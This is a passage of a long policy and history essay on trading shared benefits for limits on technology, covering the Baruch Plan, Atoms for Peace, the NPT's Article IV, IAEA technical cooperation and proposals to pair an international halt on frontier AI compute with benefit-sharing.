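# Sharing benefits in return for limits on technology: nuclear energy, genetic resources and a halt on AI computing

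## What a benefit-sharing bargain is, and what it has to do with legitimacy

A benefit-sharing bargain is an arrangement in which some states accept a limit on a technology, or open up a resource they control, and others promise them a share of the gains in return. The best-known case is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and has been in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and Article IV covers their right to peaceful nuclear energy and cooperation in its use. The Nagoya Protocol, on genetic resources, sets up a similar exchange, but the benefits are shared in return for access to a resource. A company that wants plant or microbial material from another country needs that country's permission and must give the country part of what the company gains. Lawyers call this rule access and benefit-sharing.

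In the 2020s, researchers worried about the dangers of advanced AI began to propose a worldwide halt on the largest AI computing projects. Most states have no company able to build the most advanced ("frontier") systems, and could expect little or no say in the body that ordered a halt. A guaranteed share of AI's benefits might make the halt legitimate to these states. Diplomats have argued over whether sharing a technology's benefits can make limits on it legitimate since President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace proposal of 1953.

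### Why some states restrict and others ask for something back

Dual-use technologies have both useful and dangerous uses. The standard example is uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. The same centrifuges that make fuel for power stations can make material for a bomb if they run for longer. A government that wants to stop the bomb must therefore also monitor fuel plants or persuade other states not to build them. The result is a restricting regime, a set of international rules that limits who may develop, hold or trade a technology.

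States that already own such a technology have two reasons to limit other states' access to it. Each new owner might use it, sell it or lose control of it, and would also reduce any advantage the existing owners have. Both motives lead to the same export ban, so the restricted states can't easily tell them apart and have grounds for suspicion even where the danger is real.

States that accept the limits give up more than a weapon they may never have wanted. Under the NPT they accept safeguards, the accounting and inspection of nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to detect diversion to weapons. They may end up buying abroad what they could have made at home, while the states that wrote the rules keep what they have. But they can bargain, because a ban that leaves out a dozen capable states does not protect anyone very well.

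*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five arms agreements and export-control regimes. In these cases, help with peaceful uses appears where a regime needs the agreement of states that are behind in the technology. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes nuclear energy as well as inspecting it, and the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons supports peaceful chemistry. In the START treaties, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) cut their long-range nuclear forces together, so neither needed compensation. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a club of exporters that agrees lists of sensitive goods, do not need the consent of states outside it and offer them no payment. The paper concludes that agreements use benefit-sharing to encourage participation, but it does not test whether any state joined because of the benefits.

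### What the restricting states can promise

A state that restricts others can offer them the equipment, material and know-how to make the technology, a finished service such as ready-to-use reactor fuel, or money. For AI, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides the benefits in nearly the same way, into development resources (computing power, data, skilled people and information about training methods), access to working systems, and a portion of company profits or tax revenue.

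The means of production come closest to what many restricted states want. Dennis and colleagues call this aim technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technologies without undue outside control. But the regime exists to contain those same means, so a country that receives an enrichment plant as its share of the benefits has received the dangerous technology itself.

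A finished service avoids that danger but makes the recipient dependent on a supplier that can cut it off. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading AI states might go back on their commitments and leave recipients who had planned around those commitments more vulnerable than before. States that give up making something themselves therefore often demand an assurance of supply, a guarantee that they will still be able to obtain it. The service may also be of little use to the recipient. People can benefit from advanced AI only where the infrastructure to run it exists, as *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) points out, and poorer countries often lack it.

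In a summary of the 2025 report, Clare, Manning and Dennis judge money the most flexible option for recipients. They also think it would be hard to put into practice and might not satisfy a state that wants to take part in developing the technology. The promises that restricted states value most are therefore probably often the ones that the restricting states are least willing to keep.

### Legitimacy, perceived legitimacy and inducement

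Legitimacy is a body's right to make rules that others have reason to respect. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes this normative sense from a sociological one, in which an institution is legitimate when people widely believe that it has the right to rule. Perceived legitimacy is a plainer name for that belief. An institution can have either kind of legitimacy without the other.

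On Buchanan and Keohane's account, having the right to rule means that those under the rules have a content-independent reason to comply. A club member who agreed to follow the club's rules, for example, has a reason to keep even the ones she thinks pointless. Buchanan and Keohane define ruling to include trying to secure compliance by attaching costs to disobedience or benefits to obedience. A payment for compliance is therefore a means of ruling. Like a fine, it gives a state a reason to obey, but it does not settle whether anyone had the right to issue the rule.

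Suppose a landlord forbids tenants to keep bicycles in a courtyard they have always shared, and takes twenty pounds a month off the rent of anyone who signs up to the ban. One tenant signs because she needs the money, though she still thinks the rule is unfair. The discount is an inducement, an advantage that makes joining worthwhile whether or not the joiner thinks the rule is fair. Once the discount ends, she has no reason to keep her bicycle out of the courtyard.

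The distinction also matters in practice. Buchanan and Keohane argue that support may be more stable when it rests on something other than self-interest or fear, since interests shift and threats lose their credibility. The sociologist Max Weber held a similar view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010, last revised in 2023). He thought that faith in a political order produces steadier conduct than self-interest or habit does.

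A state that ratifies a treaty has consented to it, but weak states often have little choice. Buchanan and Keohane give the World Trade Organization as an example, because a small democracy that stayed out would suffer serious costs, so its membership is hardly voluntary. States would probably face similar pressure to accept a limit on AI, since *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) expects the first signatories to press others to sign. If consent given under pressure is not enough to make a treaty legitimate, its legitimacy must also depend on the terms of the bargain.

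### Two routes from benefits to legitimacy

On the fairness route, the concern is how the burden is shared. If some states give up a technology to make everyone safer while its gains go elsewhere, those that give up the most get the least, and sharing the gains partly corrects this. Philosophers who write about the duty to obey the law have a related principle called fair play, under which anyone who accepts the benefits of a scheme sustained by others' restraint owes the same restraint in return. On this view, a state that had shared in the gains and been safer because its neighbours kept the rules would wrong those neighbours if it broke the rules.

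Buchanan and Keohane do not make a fair distribution one of their basic tests of legitimacy, although they agree that people care whether an environmental regime spreads its costs fairly as well as whether it cleans the air. Their tests are that an institution does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of human rights; that it provides benefits its members could not otherwise get; and that its conduct matches its professed procedures and goals. They concede that respect for human rights alone does not answer the complaint that rich members take an unjustifiably greater part of the benefits, but people disagree about whether fairness requires equality, and about equality of what. They would therefore make institutions release reliable information and let outsiders contest the terms, so that the argument over fair shares can continue inside the regime.

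On the performance route, a regime's legitimacy depends on whether it benefits its members. Buchanan and Keohane call their version of this test comparative benefit. An institution loses its claim to rule if it cannot perform the functions that justified creating it, and its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better without excessive transition costs. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz reached a similar position about authority in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view is that an authority is justified when people comply better with the reasons they already have by following its directives than by acting on their own judgement. For example, a government with good reason to avoid a regional nuclear arms race may do better by accepting inspection together with its neighbours than by guessing at their intentions.

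The main good of a non-proliferation regime is that fewer states have nuclear weapons, and members enjoy it whether or not anyone sends them a reactor. Help with peaceful uses adds to the regime's performance mainly if the founders made it one of the regime's purposes, as the founders of the IAEA did. But then failure to provide that help also counts against the regime. Buchanan and Keohane hold that an institution's legitimacy is in serious doubt when its conduct departs grossly and repeatedly from its professed goals. For example, if the World Trade Organization claims to bring the gains of open markets to all members but its policies consistently shut out the weaker ones, its claim to legitimacy suffers. By this test, a regime whose founders promised help and did not send it could have a weaker claim to legitimacy than one whose founders promised nothing.

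### Whether anyone can buy a right to rule

An old objection to both routes is that benefiting someone does not give you authority over them. A man who mows his neighbour's lawn well every week does not acquire the right to tell her when to be home. The philosopher A. John Simmons has developed this objection furthest. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, he distinguishes justifying a state, by showing that having one is morally better than having none, from the legitimacy of a particular state, which depends on the actual consent of the people it claims to bind. Applied to international rules, this means that a regime could be useful to all its members and still have no authority over a state that never freely agreed to it. John Rawls and Jeremy Waldron make the narrower objection that theories basing legitimacy on total welfare will convince only those who stand to gain.

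Buchanan and Keohane answer that requiring universal consent would give every tyranny a veto over valuable institutions, and that weak states have more to fear from powerful ones acting outside institutions than within them. Christopher Wellman, another philosopher in the debate, bases a state's right to rule over a person on the benefits it provides to other people. On his view, someone may have to accept limits on her liberty because they rescue others from serious danger, even if she gains nothing herself. This would make sharing benefits with her unnecessary in principle. But duties of rescue are strongest when the burden on the rescuer is small, so a share of the gains could still matter by reducing that burden.

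The objection succeeds against payment alone, since the landlord's discount gave him no authority over the courtyard. It has less force against the fairness route, where the terms entitle the restricted states to their share, so the other side may not reduce it once it no longer needs their signatures.

### Compute, and what a halt would stop

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that engineers use to train and run AI systems. Training a model means having computers work through enormous amounts of text or other data and adjust billions of internal numbers until the results improve. Inference means running a finished model to get answers, as when someone asks a chatbot a question. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication.

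A compute halt is an international ban on training above a set amount of compute, which governments would enforce by controlling chips. Chips are a useful point of control because they are expensive and specialised, and frontier training takes thousands of them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses a plan in which the United States and China would each declare their compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Its estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, is about four times that. The treaty would let people keep using existing models.

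A halt could hurt even countries that train no large models. Their citizens use models built elsewhere, and a halt would hold back better ones that might have helped their doctors and farmers. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement forgoes beneficial capabilities. They also argue that a halt must cover all countries to be effective, so these countries would lose the chance to train such models later. The limits on chips would also affect organisations that don't build frontier AI. The draft agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, a leading Nvidia data-centre chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many universities and mid-sized firms with no interest in building frontier AI could afford.

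Dependence would also deepen. The supply chain for AI chips is so concentrated that a few countries can already decide which others receive compute, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and withholding chips from states with weak administrations would disproportionately affect poorer ones. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes a "Compute South" that has to rent its chips from a "Compute North".

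In one respect a halt would be fairer than the nuclear bargain. The NPT let five states keep their weapons, whereas a compute halt would stop the leading AI powers first. The excluded states would also share in whatever safety it brought. But the leaders would still hold the best existing models and most of the chips, and in Scher and colleagues' draft the council in charge would start with only the United States and China as members.

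### Four questions to ask of a promise

A first step in judging what such a promise was worth is to check whether it legally bound a named party to do a stated thing or only recorded governments' hopes. Even a generous benefit is close to the landlord's discount if the giver may stop it at will.

One test of a benefit-sharing bargain is whether the promised benefits were funded. A duty to cooperate is easy to accept if nobody has to set money aside for it, and a fund that relies on yearly donations can shrink as soon as donors lose interest.

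Judging whether a promised benefit was delivered means looking at how much was provided and what would have happened anyway. Dennis and colleagues note that ordinary markets may spread the benefits of AI widely without any special effort, in which case a promise of access would add little. Similarly, a reactor that a country bought at the full commercial price is weak evidence that anyone kept a promise to help it.

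Did the recipients think the promise was kept? This question concerns perceived legitimacy, while the others concern what the promising states did, and the evidence for it needs more care. Governments do not always speak for their people, and they may gain by complaining. A minister who calls a promise broken may believe it, or may be trying to start a new round of bargaining. Votes, withdrawals and decisions to build a plant that the suppliers oppose are better evidence than speeches because they have more serious consequences for the government.

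## 1946 to 1970: from Atoms for Peace to Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up if other countries accepted international control of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented the offer to a new United Nations commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every activity from which a government could quickly get a bomb, including the production of fissionable material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The Authority would also take control of the world's uranium ore.

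The plan also promised benefits. The Authority would have a duty to promote peaceful uses, and it could license governments to do less dangerous work, such as running research reactors, making radioactive tracers and, to some extent, generating power. The Authority would lease them the material they needed and spread its own plants around the world. A later article in the IAEA's bulletin described the idea behind the plan as "an embryo of world government", since no state would keep a facility it could easily convert to making weapons.

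The Soviet Union objected to the penalties and to the order of steps in Baruch's plan. Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them, and the United States would stop making bombs only once the control system was working. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states keep the veto, first ban the possession, production and use of atomic weapons, and then consider how to check compliance. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side changed its position over the next six months. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that Soviet negotiators maintained that talks could not be fair while the United States had its atomic monopoly.

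Better terms would probably not have helped. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Soviet archives. His cables with Molotov, his foreign minister, show that both men cared how their position looked. When the Americans complained that the Soviet proposals left out international control, Molotov suggested adding a point on inspection, and Stalin agreed. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

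The commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report from that day in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Peaceful benefits played little part in this quarrel. The Soviet Union would have shared in them, but it was already working on atomic energy on its own and wanted the weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead.

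### Eisenhower's pool of nuclear material

By December 1953 the United States had lost its monopoly on atomic weapons. The Soviet Union had exploded several atomic devices, at least one of them involving thermonuclear reactions, and President Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that other countries, perhaps all of them, would eventually have the knowledge too. In *Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower, 1953), he proposed that the governments "principally involved", which had to include the Soviet Union, give some of their uranium and fissionable material to an international atomic energy agency. He did not revive Baruch's proposal for world-wide ownership.

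The agency would store the material safely and, more importantly, work out how to allocate it to peaceful purposes. Its experts would apply atomic energy to agriculture and medicine, with the special purpose of providing electricity in what Eisenhower called "the power-starved areas of the world". He expected early contributions to be small, but he saw a great advantage in letting the powers begin without first agreeing on a complete system of world-wide inspection, which the negotiators of 1946 had failed to do.

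Eisenhower also hoped the pool would begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's stockpiles, because uranium-235 held by the agency could not be used in bombs. This made it an unusual benefit-sharing bargain, since the limit fell on the donors. In the speech, he did not ask the countries receiving material to renounce weapons or give up anything else in return.

### What governments did instead

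The agreements that followed reversed this arrangement. American law had kept nearly all reactor technology secret, but a new Atomic Energy Act, which Eisenhower signed in August 1954, let the government share it with other countries under bilateral agreements. The recipient promised to use what it received only for peaceful purposes and let American inspectors check. In return it could usually lease enriched uranium for a research reactor, a small reactor used for experiments, training and making medical isotopes rather than generating electricity. The United States also offered to pay up to half the cost of building one. In 1956, when governments met to settle the international agency's charter, the United States said it had negotiated cooperation agreements with 39 nations, according to a statement in a collection kept by the human-rights group ICAAD.

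Governments released knowledge more quickly than any other benefit. According to John Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* (2006), American officials had reviewed 25,000 technical reports by February 1956, declassifying about a third completely and opening about a quarter to industry engineers with limited clearance. In August 1955, at a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, hundreds of scientists and engineers learned about reactors that had been secret a year or two before. Soviet and American researchers discussed them relatively openly for the first time since the war.

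The conference was also useful for spying. Krige argues that scientists went to Geneva partly to judge how far their rivals had got, and that sharing knowledge and watching others were parts of the same policy. Still, these motives did not reduce what engineers from countries without reactors learned from the open lectures.

Governments did not approve the Statute of the IAEA until October 1956, and the agency began operations the following year, according to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*. The Statute tasked the agency with providing materials, services and equipment for peaceful uses, with due consideration for the needs of the "under-developed areas of the world". It also told the agency to ensure, so far as it could, that nobody used its help for military purposes. However, the Statute did not require members to contribute to the pool of fissionable material. They could make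 available as much as they thought advisable, on terms they agreed with the agency, and could keep the material in their own stores.

Inspection was already contentious. At the conference on the Statute, India's chief atomic scientist, Homi Bhabha, objected that safeguards would fall on countries that needed help but not on those advanced enough to do without it. India made much the same complaint about the NPT ten years later.

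### Why the pool failed

The Soviet Union objected to Eisenhower's terms for the pool. It first asked for a pledge not to use nuclear weapons, and Molotov pointed out to the Americans in 1954 that power reactors would spread bomb material, since they make plutonium. The United States went ahead with its bilateral agreements while the talks dragged on.

By the time the agency opened, its best potential customers could already lease enriched uranium from the United States, often with a subsidy, so they had little reason to go through an international office in Vienna. Suppliers also preferred direct deals, which let them choose their customers and earn goodwill. Uranium turned out to be far less scarce than people had feared in the 1940s, so an international store had less to offer.

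In the 1950s, the United States offered the IAEA 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. In one of the few early transactions, Japan asked for about three tonnes of natural uranium for a research reactor, and Canada supplied it through the agency. The IAEA had become a broker, and the joint reduction of military stockpiles that Eisenhower had described never took place.

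The Americans had partly intended that imbalance. Krige quotes a planning document in which Eisenhower's aides suggested a contribution that the United States could spare but the Soviet Union would find hard to match. If the Soviets matched it, they would have less material for bombs, and if they refused, they would lose the propaganda contest. Krige calls the whole initiative a propaganda exercise with several purposes, including to distract attention from the growth of the American arsenal, from 841 weapons in 1952 to 18,638 in 1960, and to persuade reluctant American companies to enter nuclear power. His evidence here is strong because it comes from the planners' own papers. He also links the speech to the outcry over the Bravo hydrogen-bomb test, which spread fallout over a Japanese fishing boat, but that test took place in March 1954, three months after Eisenhower spoke.

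The historian Jacob Darwin Hamblin focuses more on the countries that were supposed to benefit. In the 1940s, according to a review of his book *The Wretched Atom* in E-International Relations, American officials encouraged India, Brazil and Argentina to apply atomic science to farming and public health. That work needed only radioisotopes, a by-product of American weapons production, so it kept these countries from competing for uranium. Hamblin found that the benefits could be doubtful even in these fields. American government scientists, for example, found no significant difference between the effects of atomic radiation and ordinary X-rays on plant growth. Japan, which wanted electricity, turned to Britain for a power plant in 1957 once it was clear that the Americans did not intend to supply one.

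Hamblin (2023) says that the American promise of the peaceful atom began as a propaganda tool, and that governments around the world then adopted it for their own purposes, such as energy independence, modernisation or hiding a bomb programme. When the superpowers asked other governments to renounce the bomb in the 1960s, those governments had been hearing about the peaceful atom for a decade and cited that promise in reply.

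### Negotiating the treaty, 1965 to 1968

In 1958, Ireland proposed a UN resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons. Serious drafting of the treaty began in 1965, the year after China's first nuclear test, in the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. Each Cold War bloc had five seats (France left its seat empty), and eight members belonged to neither bloc, among them India, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden.

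The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a draft treaty in 1965, but neither draft had an article on peaceful uses. The eight non-aligned members said that a treaty should accompany or lead to steps to halt the arms race. In November 1965 the General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for an acceptable balance of obligations between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Negotiators quoted that phrase for the next three years.

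West Germany, Japan and Italy were building nuclear industries, and feared that inspectors would slow them down or pass on commercial secrets while American, Soviet and British firms worked undisturbed. They wanted the treaty to leave civilian work alone. Poorer countries demanded more, because a promise not to interfere does little for a country with no nuclear industry.

The identical drafts that the superpowers submitted in August 1967 met part of the first demand by recognising a right to peaceful nuclear energy and a right to take part in exchanges of information. In September, Mexico, which had just led the negotiation of a treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America, proposed that states able to help develop peaceful nuclear energy should have a duty to do so, especially in the territories of states without nuclear weapons. It also wanted articles on peaceful nuclear explosions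 and on disarmament talks. Much of this entered the draft of January 1968. During the General Assembly's debate that spring, delegates won the extension of the exchange to equipment and materials, and a commitment by all parties to facilitate it.

The preamble of the final text keeps the narrower wording, referring to the fullest possible exchange of "scientific information" alone, while Article IV also covers equipment and materials. The non-nuclear states also obtained Article III, paragraph 3, which requires inspections to comply with Article IV and avoid hampering economic or technological development. On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

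### Why India refused

India abstained and has never signed. Its government had wanted a treaty that also limited the existing nuclear powers, and it objected that this one stopped only the countries without weapons. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which included China and permanently excluded India. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and its leaders did not think the assurances offered by the great powers were adequate protection against a nuclear neighbour.

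They also objected to the ban on peaceful explosions. Many engineers then expected to use nuclear charges to dig harbours and canals. A device for that purpose is physically much the same as a bomb, so Article II forbids non-nuclear states to make either. Brazil raised the same objection. V. C. Trivedi, the Indian ambassador in Geneva, told the committee that the restriction amounted to atomic apartheid in economic development. India exploded a device in 1974 and called it peaceful.

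A share of the benefits could not easily have met these complaints. Without a treaty, India had already obtained a research reactor from Canada and an American contract for two power reactors at Tarapur. It wanted the freedom to develop the technology itself, and security against China.

### Article IV, clause by clause

The article has two paragraphs, and the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* is short enough to take phrase by phrase. (UNODA is the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs.)

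Paragraph 1 of Article IV begins "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right" of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy. The drafters therefore treated the right as one that states already had. The clause only prevents other parties from using the rest of the treaty as an argument against a civilian programme, and does not provide any state with a reactor. The right covers "research, production and use", and states hold it "without discrimination", so a supplier cannot claim that the treaty reserves some civilian technology for certain states.

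States must also exercise the right "in conformity with Articles I and II". Article I forbids the nuclear powers to help anyone acquire nuclear weapons, and Article II forbids other states to make them, acquire them or seek help in making them. Paragraph 1 therefore does not protect a programme that is a cover for a bomb. But the drafters did not say when a civilian programme becomes an attempt to manufacture a weapon. Article IV does not mention enrichment, and governments have argued since 2002 over whether the right includes it. The condition also omits Article III, which requires inspection, so a state that has broken its safeguards duties can argue that it keeps the right as long as it has not broken Article II.

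Under paragraph 2, all parties have a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, and they undertake to "facilitate" it. "Facilitate" is a weak verb, because a government facilitates trade when it issues an export licence without delay, even if the buyer pays the full commercial price. A government that refuses a licence can answer that the exchange was not possible, because Article I forbids it to assist a weapons programme in any way. The exporting government itself decides whether that reason applies.

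The second sentence of Article IV(2) adds that parties "in a position to do so shall also co-operate in contributing" to peaceful applications of nuclear energy, especially in the territories of parties without nuclear weapons, with "due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world". The last phrase closely follows the IAEA Statute. "Shall" makes this a legal duty, but each government judges for itself whether it is in a position to help, and a rich state that gave a single training course could claim to have cooperated.

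The drafters made Article IV less exact than Article III. Under Article III, states without nuclear weapons must begin negotiating a safeguards agreement within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the agreement must take effect within eighteen months after talks begin. Article IV specifies no sum of money, deadline or technology, and it names no arbiter. Article VIII provides for a conference after five years to review whether the parties are realising the treaty's purposes, and for more at five-year intervals if a majority want them, but a review conference has no stated power to rule that a supplier has failed to meet its obligations. A disappointed state could withdraw under Article X, but only by declaring that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The lack of a reactor would be unlikely to qualify. Article IV therefore does poorly at binding a named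 party to do a stated thing, although it is more than a statement of hopes.

### Peaceful explosions and disarmament

Article V is in some ways a better promise than Article IV because it settled the price rule, the supplier and the forum, which Article IV left open. The parties undertook to ensure that non-nuclear states would receive the potential benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. The charge for the devices was to be as low as possible and exclude research and development costs. States would obtain the service through an international body in which non-nuclear states had adequate representation, or directly from a nuclear power, and talks on the arrangements were to begin as soon as possible. The article was also the answer to India and Brazil, since the nuclear powers would carry out the explosions for countries that could not have their own explosives.

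Nobody ever received the service. The United States carried out 27 peaceful test explosions between 1961 and 1973, which showed that nuclear charges could dig craters and release natural gas. But the cratering explosions threw radioactive dust into the air, and the gas was contaminated. The 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere also made large excavations near a border legally doubtful, because it forbade explosions that spread debris into other countries. In 1970 an American commission on a new Atlantic-Pacific canal advised against relying on nuclear excavation. The United States ended its programme in 1977. The Soviet Union continued for another decade and carried out more than a hundred explosions, all on its own territory.

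The IAEA studied peaceful nuclear explosions through the 1970s, but governments never concluded the special agreement that Article V called for. In 1996 they opened for signature the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also prohibits peaceful explosions, and in 2000 the NPT's members agreed to interpret Article V in light of that treaty. The nuclear powers withheld nothing that proved useful, so it would be unfair to say they broke a promise. But non-nuclear states had given up the right to make such devices partly in return for the promised benefits. A bargain over a young technology can fail because the expected benefits never appear, and terms for sharing them fairly do not protect the recipient from that.

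Article VI addresses the non-nuclear states' other demand. Each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. The article requires only negotiation and sets no deadline for eliminating any weapon. Disarmament and an end to the arms race had been the main issue for Sweden and India, ahead of reactors, and India judged the promise too weak to change its decision.

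### Was Article IV the price of adherence?

Diplomats and scholars often describe the NPT as a bargain in which most states gave up the bomb in exchange for help with peaceful energy and a promise of disarmament. The drafting history gives this some support. Peaceful-use language was missing in 1965, appeared in 1967 and grew stronger in 1968, each time after states without weapons had pressed for it. The superpowers presumably conceded it because they thought it would affect how many states signed. According to the *E-International Relations* review of Hamblin's account, the United States also became more willing to share nuclear power after China's test, partly to lure countries such as India and Iran away from weapons. Iran's ratification of the treaty in 1970 fits the argument, but India's refusal does not.

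The bargain reading is weaker as an explanation of what a state gained by joining. Article IV limits its promises to parties, but nothing in the treaty forbids trade with countries outside it. Article III, paragraph 2, requires only that certain exports to states without nuclear weapons come under safeguards. A government could stay out, accept inspection of the one reactor it wanted to buy, and keep the rest of its programme free of inspection. India's contract for Tarapur shows that suppliers were willing to sell on such terms. Because non-members could also buy reactors, access to nuclear trade cannot explain much about who joined.

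Many of the treaty's early members had no nuclear programme and would not have built a bomb even without the treaty. They gave up almost nothing by joining, so they needed little in return. Their membership is therefore weaker evidence about Article IV than the conduct of the states that could have built a bomb.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a different explanation in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). In their game-theoretic model, most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers and will renounce the bomb if they expect their neighbours to do the same. A few want the bomb regardless and have to be coerced. The superpowers could do this, but each would suffer if it restrained its own allies while the other let its allies arm, so they had to act together. Enforcement would have been too great a burden if many states had resisted, but most complied voluntarily.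 On this view, the treaty was both a grand bargain and a superpower cartel. The majority received the restraint of others, which resembles the performance route to legitimacy more than a payment.

Coe and Vaynman support the model with documents from the negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. They trace the superpowers' cooperation to bad experience with France and China, allies that had acquired the bomb.

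Historians have disputed that last step. Among the reviews in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), Julia Macdonald finds the model convincing but asks how far it applies once there are no longer two superpowers to enforce the rules. Leopoldo Nuti is less persuaded, arguing that the Soviet Union worried far more about West Germany than about China, and that Washington changed course mainly because Soviet missiles had made the United States itself vulnerable. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that the treaty became possible once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. *Into the bargain*, a dissertation on the making of the treaty between 1958 and 1970, rejects explanations based on superpower hegemony, détente or the dangers of the weapon itself. It describes the treaty as a tangle of contradictory rights, privileges and obligations, which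 is plausible for a text drafted to satisfy so many different governments.

These disagreements are mostly about why the superpowers wanted a treaty. The best evidence of other states' motives is the conduct of the countries that hesitated. West Germany signed in 1969 but ratified only in 1975, after European governments had agreed with the IAEA how its inspections would work alongside their own system. Japan, which had similar concerns, ratified in 1976. Neither country needed aid, and both had pressed for peaceful-use language to ensure that the treaty would not handicap industries they were already building. South Korea ratified in 1975 under pressure from the United States and from Canada, which was selling it a reactor. Canada did use technology as an inducement, but in a contract with one buyer.

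For countries with the means to build a bomb, paragraph 1 of Article IV probably mattered more than paragraph 2, because it removed an objection to joining. Poorer states had fought for the promise of help in paragraph 2 and could later invoke it against suppliers, but there is little evidence that it brought in a state that would otherwise have armed itself. Pakistan voted for the treaty in the General Assembly in 1968 but then declined to sign it while India stayed out.

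## 1957 to 2026: what IAEA technical cooperation delivered, and whether it helped weapons programmes

Article IV names no organisation to arrange the cooperation it calls for, and much of the work has fallen to the IAEA. The agency's technical cooperation programme trains scientists, sends experts and buys equipment for member states. The programme is the easiest part of the Article IV promise to check, because the IAEA publishes yearly accounts of it. It is also the part that has drawn suspicion that peaceful help went into weapons programmes, and political scientists have tried to test that suspicion with statistics.

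### How a state obtains help

The IAEA plans its programme in two-year cycles. For the 2026–27 cycle, it sent out guidelines in January 2024, and governments had until the end of May to submit a list of project ideas and until the end of August to submit draft designs. IAEA staff reviewed the drafts twice in early 2025, and governments sent final versions in May. In November a committee examined the whole programme, and the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, approved it. A hospital that wanted its staff trained in radiotherapy therefore waited almost two years from the call for proposals to the start of the cycle.

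Governments choose which projects to propose. The IAEA encourages them to work from a country programme framework, an agreed list of national needs that nuclear techniques could meet, such as cancer treatment or pest control. IAEA staff then check whether each proposal is technically feasible and whether it raises any safety, security or safeguards problem, according to the agency's *TC Programme Reference Desk*. The IAEA does not supply radiation sources until a country has an adequate system of radiation safety. All recipients except the least developed countries pay 5 per cent of the estimated core funding of each new national project, at least half of it before work starts. Large purchases usually need another contributor as well, often the government itself.

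The IAEA also advises governments to budget based on what they received in the previous cycle. It repeated this advice in its February 2026 note, which opened preparations for 2028–29, and told governments to allow for longer projects still running. This keeps proposals realistic, but it makes the size of a country's programme depend heavily on past allocations, whatever its current needs.

### Compulsory money for inspection, voluntary money for help

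Most of the money comes from the Technical Cooperation Fund. Each year the IAEA's members agree a target for the fund, and each member has a share of it, from 25 per cent for the United States down to 0.001 per cent (€960 in 2024) for the smallest and poorest states. The shares are voluntary, so a state that pays nothing breaks no legal duty.

The IAEA pays for its inspections mainly from its regular budget. Members must contribute to this budget, and a state that falls two years behind can lose its vote. The regular budget also pays the staff who manage technical cooperation, but it doesn't fund the projects. The IAEA's funding for inspecting states without nuclear weapons is therefore more reliable than its funding for helping them.

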